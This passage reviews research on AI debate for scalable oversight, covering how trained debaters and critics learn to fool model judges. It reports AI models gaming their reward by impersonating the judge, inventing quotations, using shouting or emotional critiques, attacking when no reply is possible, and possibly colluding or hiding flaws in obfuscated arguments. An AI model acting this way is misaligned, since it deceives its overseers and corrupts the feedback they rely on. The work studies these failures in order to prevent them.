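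Julian Michael, first author of the 2023 experiment with human debaters, also wants more training but expects it to need many people. In *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk from late 2024, Michael said that experiments had made supervisors more accurate, but the goal was to train more accurate models. Michael also said that models were rather poor at both debating and judging, and thought debate would need a lot of human feedback and as much investment as developers already put into RLHF.

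### From prompted debaters to trained ones

Google DeepMind's 2024 study, *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, used prompted debaters on nine tasks, including mathematics, code, logic and questions about images. Judges did better with debate than with consultancy on every kind of task. However, weaker judges that could see everything the debaters saw did little or no better with a debate than when answering alone.

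Kenton's team also chose the most persuasive of four drafts for each speech, as a rough substitute for training. This didn't make judges more accurate, and neither did using three rounds of debate instead of one. They called both results mildly negative signs for debate as a training method, but said the full test would be to train debaters on the judge's verdicts.

Arnesen, Rein and Michael did this on a small scale later in 2024. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, they trained Llama-3-8B to argue about the QuALITY stories, which the judge couldn't read. The judge was GPT-4 Turbo, which they had trained on human verdicts from earlier debate experiments. Without that training, it agreed with a consultant 72% of the time, although the consultant was right only half the time.

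As the debaters learned to win, the judge's accuracy rose by 4 percentage points. Training consultants did not improve accuracy. The trained debaters quoted nearly twice as much of the story as they had before training, while the trained consultants quoted less and repeated themselves more. The debaters won about as often with a second model judge, GPT-4o, as with the judge used in training. The consultants' success carried over much less well, which suggests that they had partly learned the quirks of one judge.

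The experiment gives less support to the idea that debaters expose each other's mistakes. The judge was right 68% of the time after reading one consultant and 75% after reading two, who argued for different answers without seeing each other's speeches. After a debate, it was right 77% of the time. Most of debate's advantage over a single consultant therefore came from presenting both sides, and the debaters' replies to each other added at most 2 percentage points.

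The experimenters also told each debater which answer to defend. This let them measure the judge's accuracy, but not whether training made a debater more likely to choose the correct answer.

### Gemini against a weaker Gemini

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues measured this in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, published in August 2026. They trained one model, in the class of Gemini 2.5 Flash, to play both debaters. Alice solved a competition mathematics problem, Bob criticised her solution, and a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged whether her final answer was correct. The judge voted eight times. Alice's reward was the share of votes she won, and Bob received the rest.

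The researchers never updated the judge. They used the correct answers only to measure progress, except in one comparison, where they trained a model directly on those answers to estimate how well it could perform with the best possible judge. In another comparison, they trained Alice without Bob.

At its best, the model trained without Bob solved 72.6% of new problems. The model trained with Bob solved 74.7%, and the one rewarded using the correct answers solved 77.3%. Debate recovered 2.1 of the 4.7 points lost by relying on the judge, or about 45%.

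The difference over time was larger. Alice's accuracy stayed near its peak with Bob, but without him it peaked and then fell while her reward kept rising. This matters because a developer who doesn't know the correct answers can't tell when accuracy has peaked, and so can't stop training there.

The researchers tracked the judge with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC). If the judge accepts TP correct answers and FP wrong ones, and rejects TN wrong answers and FN correct ones, then

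MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)).

The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth. Suppose 70 of 100 answers are correct, and the judge accepts 65 of these and 10 of the 30 wrong ones. The judge's MCC is 0.63. If Alice learns to make wrong answers persuasive, the judge might accept 68 of the correct answers and 25 of the wrong ones. Alice's reward, the share of her answers that the judge accepts, rises from 75% to 93%, but the judge's MCC falls to 0.25. The MCC fell steadily in the runs without Bob and held up much longer in the runs with him.

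Without Bob, Alice learned to insert text that imitated the judge or an approving opponent. She did this in about 90% of her solutions by the time training was 30% complete, and in nearly all of them by 60%. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500. With Bob present, she still took mathematical shortcuts but no longer impersonated anyone.

The evidence is stronger for the stable accuracy than for the claim that debate recovered 45% of the gap, which depends on a single run with the correct answers as the reward. If that run's peak had been one point higher, the figure would have been 37%, and if it had been one point lower, 57%. Kenton's team puts the probability that debate had the higher peak at 99.87%, but acknowledges that this is overconfident because it counts repeated attempts at the same problem as independent.

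When the researchers weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its response to 50 words, Alice fooled it sooner. Letting her reply to Bob then raised her accuracy almost to the level she reached with the normal judge and no reply. Her reply had made no difference with the normal judge, so a developer who tested only that judge might have concluded that longer debates were useless.

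The team also told Alice to give wrong answers. Alice did so at first, but soon learned through training to solve the problems correctly. This shows that the reward can override an instruction, but it is a mild test, because a model that acted to preserve its bad behaviour might respond differently. DeepMind's team warns that two such models could collude to fool the judge.

### Critics who learn to fool the judge

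In early experiments, Bob could write as much as he liked. His critiques grew longer, and because the judge preferred long critiques, he won almost every debate and Alice's accuracy collapsed. The researchers then limited him to between 50 and 150 words, and all the debate results above depend on such a limit. The researchers think hacking the judge is probably the default outcome of debate training unless the rules restrict the players.

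Even with the limit, Bob used bold type and capital letters and demanded that the judge reject Alice's "catastrophic" errors. With the weakened judge, he invented quotations from her solution. His instructions told him to confirm correct solutions, but he earned no reward for doing so and eventually almost stopped. DeepMind's team partly tolerates this because it wants Alice's answers to hold up under the harshest possible criticism and doesn't keep Bob's speeches. But the 150-word limit that stops Bob from bluffing may also leave him too little room to explain a subtle mistake.

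Wells and colleagues found the most extreme form of this behaviour. Their critic learned to condemn every solution in emotional language. In debates where it spoke twice, it first agreed that the solution was correct and then attacked it in the final speech, when the other debater could no longer reply. The judge increasingly rejected correct solutions, yet the solutions kept improving.

This is possible because training compares several solutions to the same problem. Suppose the judge accepts only 10% of correct solutions and 2% of wrong ones. If half of the solutions are correct, its verdicts are right 54% of the time. But it accepts correct solutions five times as often as wrong ones, so the model learns to produce more correct solutions. Measuring only the judge's accuracy wouldn't detect this improvement, and that is one of the best arguments for running the training.

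Kenton, Janzer and colleagues attribute the difference between the two results mainly to the setup. Wells's team used Qwen3-30B, which could solve most of its mathematics problems before training, so they limited how long it could reason to leave room for improvement. The Gemini model still had to learn both to solve its problems and to criticise solutions. The word limits probably matter too, since DeepMind's own critic took over without them. Wells's main results also come from a single run of each protocol, so part of the difference could be due to chance.

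It is also unclear whether developers need to train the critic. When Kenton's team replaced Bob with a critic that didn't learn, debate worked no better than having no critic. The research group Arcadia Alignment found almost the opposite in 2026. It generated 50 solutions to each problem and up to 50 critiques of each solution, then calculated which ones would win if each side picked its best from a sample, which imitates some of the pressure of training without changing the model. Adding a critic made the chosen solutions more accurate in most settings and often stopped them from exploiting the judge, but choosing stronger critiques made no measurable difference.

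Arcadia's main experiments covered only 28 problems, and selecting among existing critiques can't produce a tactic that none of them contains. Kenton's comparison, though, was preliminary. If an untrained critic is enough, developers could avoid much of Bob's judge hacking by never rewarding him for it. But they would lose the opponent who is supposed to find new flaws as Alice finds new ways to hide them.

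### When a critic helps a weak judge

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, looked for conditions under which a critic is useful, without training any models. One model proposed an answer to a programming problem or a logic puzzle, a copy of it acted as the critic and agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was correct. In consultancy, the first model defended its answer without a critic.

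They scored judges by macro-F1. The F1 score for a verdict such as "correct" combines how often the judge is right when it gives that verdict and what share of the answers that deserve that verdict get it. Macro-F1 averages the scores for "correct" and "incorrect". The table shows debate's improvement over consultancy in percentage points.

| Debater and judge | Task | Gain in macro-F1 | Gain in accuracy |
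|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, judged by Opus 4.5 | Logic | 15.7 | 10.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, judged by Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 14.0 | 10.8 |
| Qwen3.5-122B, judged by Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 14.0 | 7.6 |
| gpt-oss-120B, judged by gpt-oss-20B | Code | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, judged by Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 0.6 |

Debate helped the first three judges mainly by making them accept fewer wrong answers. In these pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge did much less checking once a critic joined, tending to summarise its objections instead. Elasky and colleagues suggest that developers test for both conditions before they rely on debate. With only five pairings, they can't separate the effect of these conditions from that of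 the models' general ability.

A reader objected online that macro-F1 could favour debate unfairly. It rewards judges who give both verdicts about equally often, and consultants make judges say "correct" more often. If half of the answers are right and two judges guess at random, the one who says "correct" half the time scores 0.50, while the one who says it nine times out of ten scores about 0.40.

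The team replied that plain accuracy has the opposite fault, since a judge who accepts everything is 70% accurate if 70% of answers are right. The team also calculated what random judges would score if they said "correct" as often as the real ones. For the larger Qwen pair, this accounted for about 1 point of the 14-point gain. The accuracy figures in the last column, which come from this exchange, are lower, but the same three pairings benefit, so the objection reduces the result without overturning it.

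The same reader pointed out that a critic who may agree with the answer is more like the judge's assistant than an opponent. The team accepted that its debates were not adversarial, so the debates provide little evidence about critics who benefit from misleading the judge, like those that Wells and Kenton trained.

The team later added mathematics. With the gpt-oss models, judges scored 0.750 when they saw only the answer, 0.746 after debate and 0.682 after consultancy. Debate therefore outscored consultancy because consultancy made the judges worse, while debate gave no improvement over seeing the answer alone.

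### Whether these runs could reveal obfuscation

Alice has few chances to build an obfuscated argument in competition mathematics, because Bob and the judge see her whole solution and the judge could solve about two-thirds of the problems without her. In Elasky's programming tasks, a critic can often refute a wrong program with a single input on which it fails. None of these debates split a claim into subclaims and followed only one, and none used prover-estimator debate for training.

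One side experiment comes closer. Kenton's team trained Bob to say whether Alice's answers were correct, rewarding him for matching the true answers, and he became reasonably good at it. When they then rewarded him for persuading the judge of the correct verdict, he improved only slowly. Obfuscation could explain this, because Bob would be able to detect a wrong answer without being able to show why it was wrong. But a judge that was inconsistent or too hard to persuade would produce the same result, and the researchers suspect one of these problems. They could distinguish these explanations by checking how often Bob identifies the first false step in solutions that he correctly calls wrong.

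The trained models also still win by using capital letters and fake verdicts. Like the human debaters in 2020, they have little incentive to learn subtler tactics while easier ones work. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* likewise leaves open whether stronger debaters would start using obfuscated arguments.

The word limit could even encourage obfuscated arguments, because it applies to Bob's critique but not to Alice's solution. If training continued on problems with longer solutions, Alice could spread a weakness over many steps, and Bob would have only 150 words to explain it. Training runs are well suited to testing this because nobody has to teach Alice to do it. But the runs would need harder tasks, and researchers can score those only if they have the answers. For tasks without clear answers, DeepMind's team suggests using a stronger model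 as a substitute for the truth. If that model shares the judge's blind spots, a run that teaches Alice to exploit them will look successful.

### Whether model judges predict human ones

Human and model judges can be equally accurate on average. In Rahman and colleagues' experiment, model judges were right after 69.8% of debates, almost exactly as often as human judges. Model judges given human-like backgrounds and beliefs reached 78.5%. *Debatable Intelligence* (2025) found that some models' ratings of debate speeches agreed with people's ratings about as well as people's ratings agreed with each other, although strong models tended to give lower scores.

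For training, it matters more whether model and human judges make the same mistakes than whether they are equally accurate. Two judges who are each right 70% of the time could disagree on as many as 60% of yes-or-no questions. A debater trained against one of them would learn to exploit errors that the other doesn't make. In the experiment by Carro and colleagues, the same debates helped people but not most of the models.

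Results with one model judge are a poor guide even to results with another model judge. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained small models on school mathematics with different judges and no critic. The share of wrong answers that the judge accepted rose from 16% to 47% with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge, from 27% to 89% with an OLMo judge of the same size, and from 28% to 76% with a slightly larger Llama judge.

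Wang also questions the common approach of pairing a strong model with a weak judge in the hope that the gap between them resembles the gap between future AI systems and people. In Wang's runs, how badly a model fooled its judge depended more clearly on the judge's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones than on the gap, though Wang could not formally separate the two explanations with 12 combinations of model and judge. If the judge's own weaknesses matter most, researchers will have to study human weaknesses in people, because no choice of weaker model will reproduce them.

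The tricks that the Gemini models learned are further evidence of this. A solution that announces "The judge is convinced" would hardly fool a person, so part of debate's benefit in that experiment may have come from blocking a trick that works only on models. Long critiques and confident language might fool people too. Nobody knows what share of these tricks work only on models, because none of these teams showed their trained debaters' arguments to human judges.

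Training runs can already do much of what human debaters did in 2020. They turn up dishonest tactics that nobody planned, faster than people can and with debaters that have a real incentive to win. Researchers can use each tactic to decide which rule to change next. But training runs can't show whether a rule that protects Gemini Flash Lite also protects a person, or whether a model judge applies the standards people would want when a question has no checkable answer.

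A fairly small human study could begin to connect the two. Researchers could save debates from early and late in a training run and have people judge both sets without knowing which is which. Collecting about 290 verdicts on each set, enough to detect a ten-point fall in accuracy, would take a little over 100 hours, compared with thousands of hours for people to judge a whole run. If people's accuracy held steady when the model judge's did, developers could screen new protocols with model judges and test the promising ones with people. If only people's accuracy fell, the debaters would have learned something that misleads people but not the model judge, and researchers could look for it in the late transcripts.
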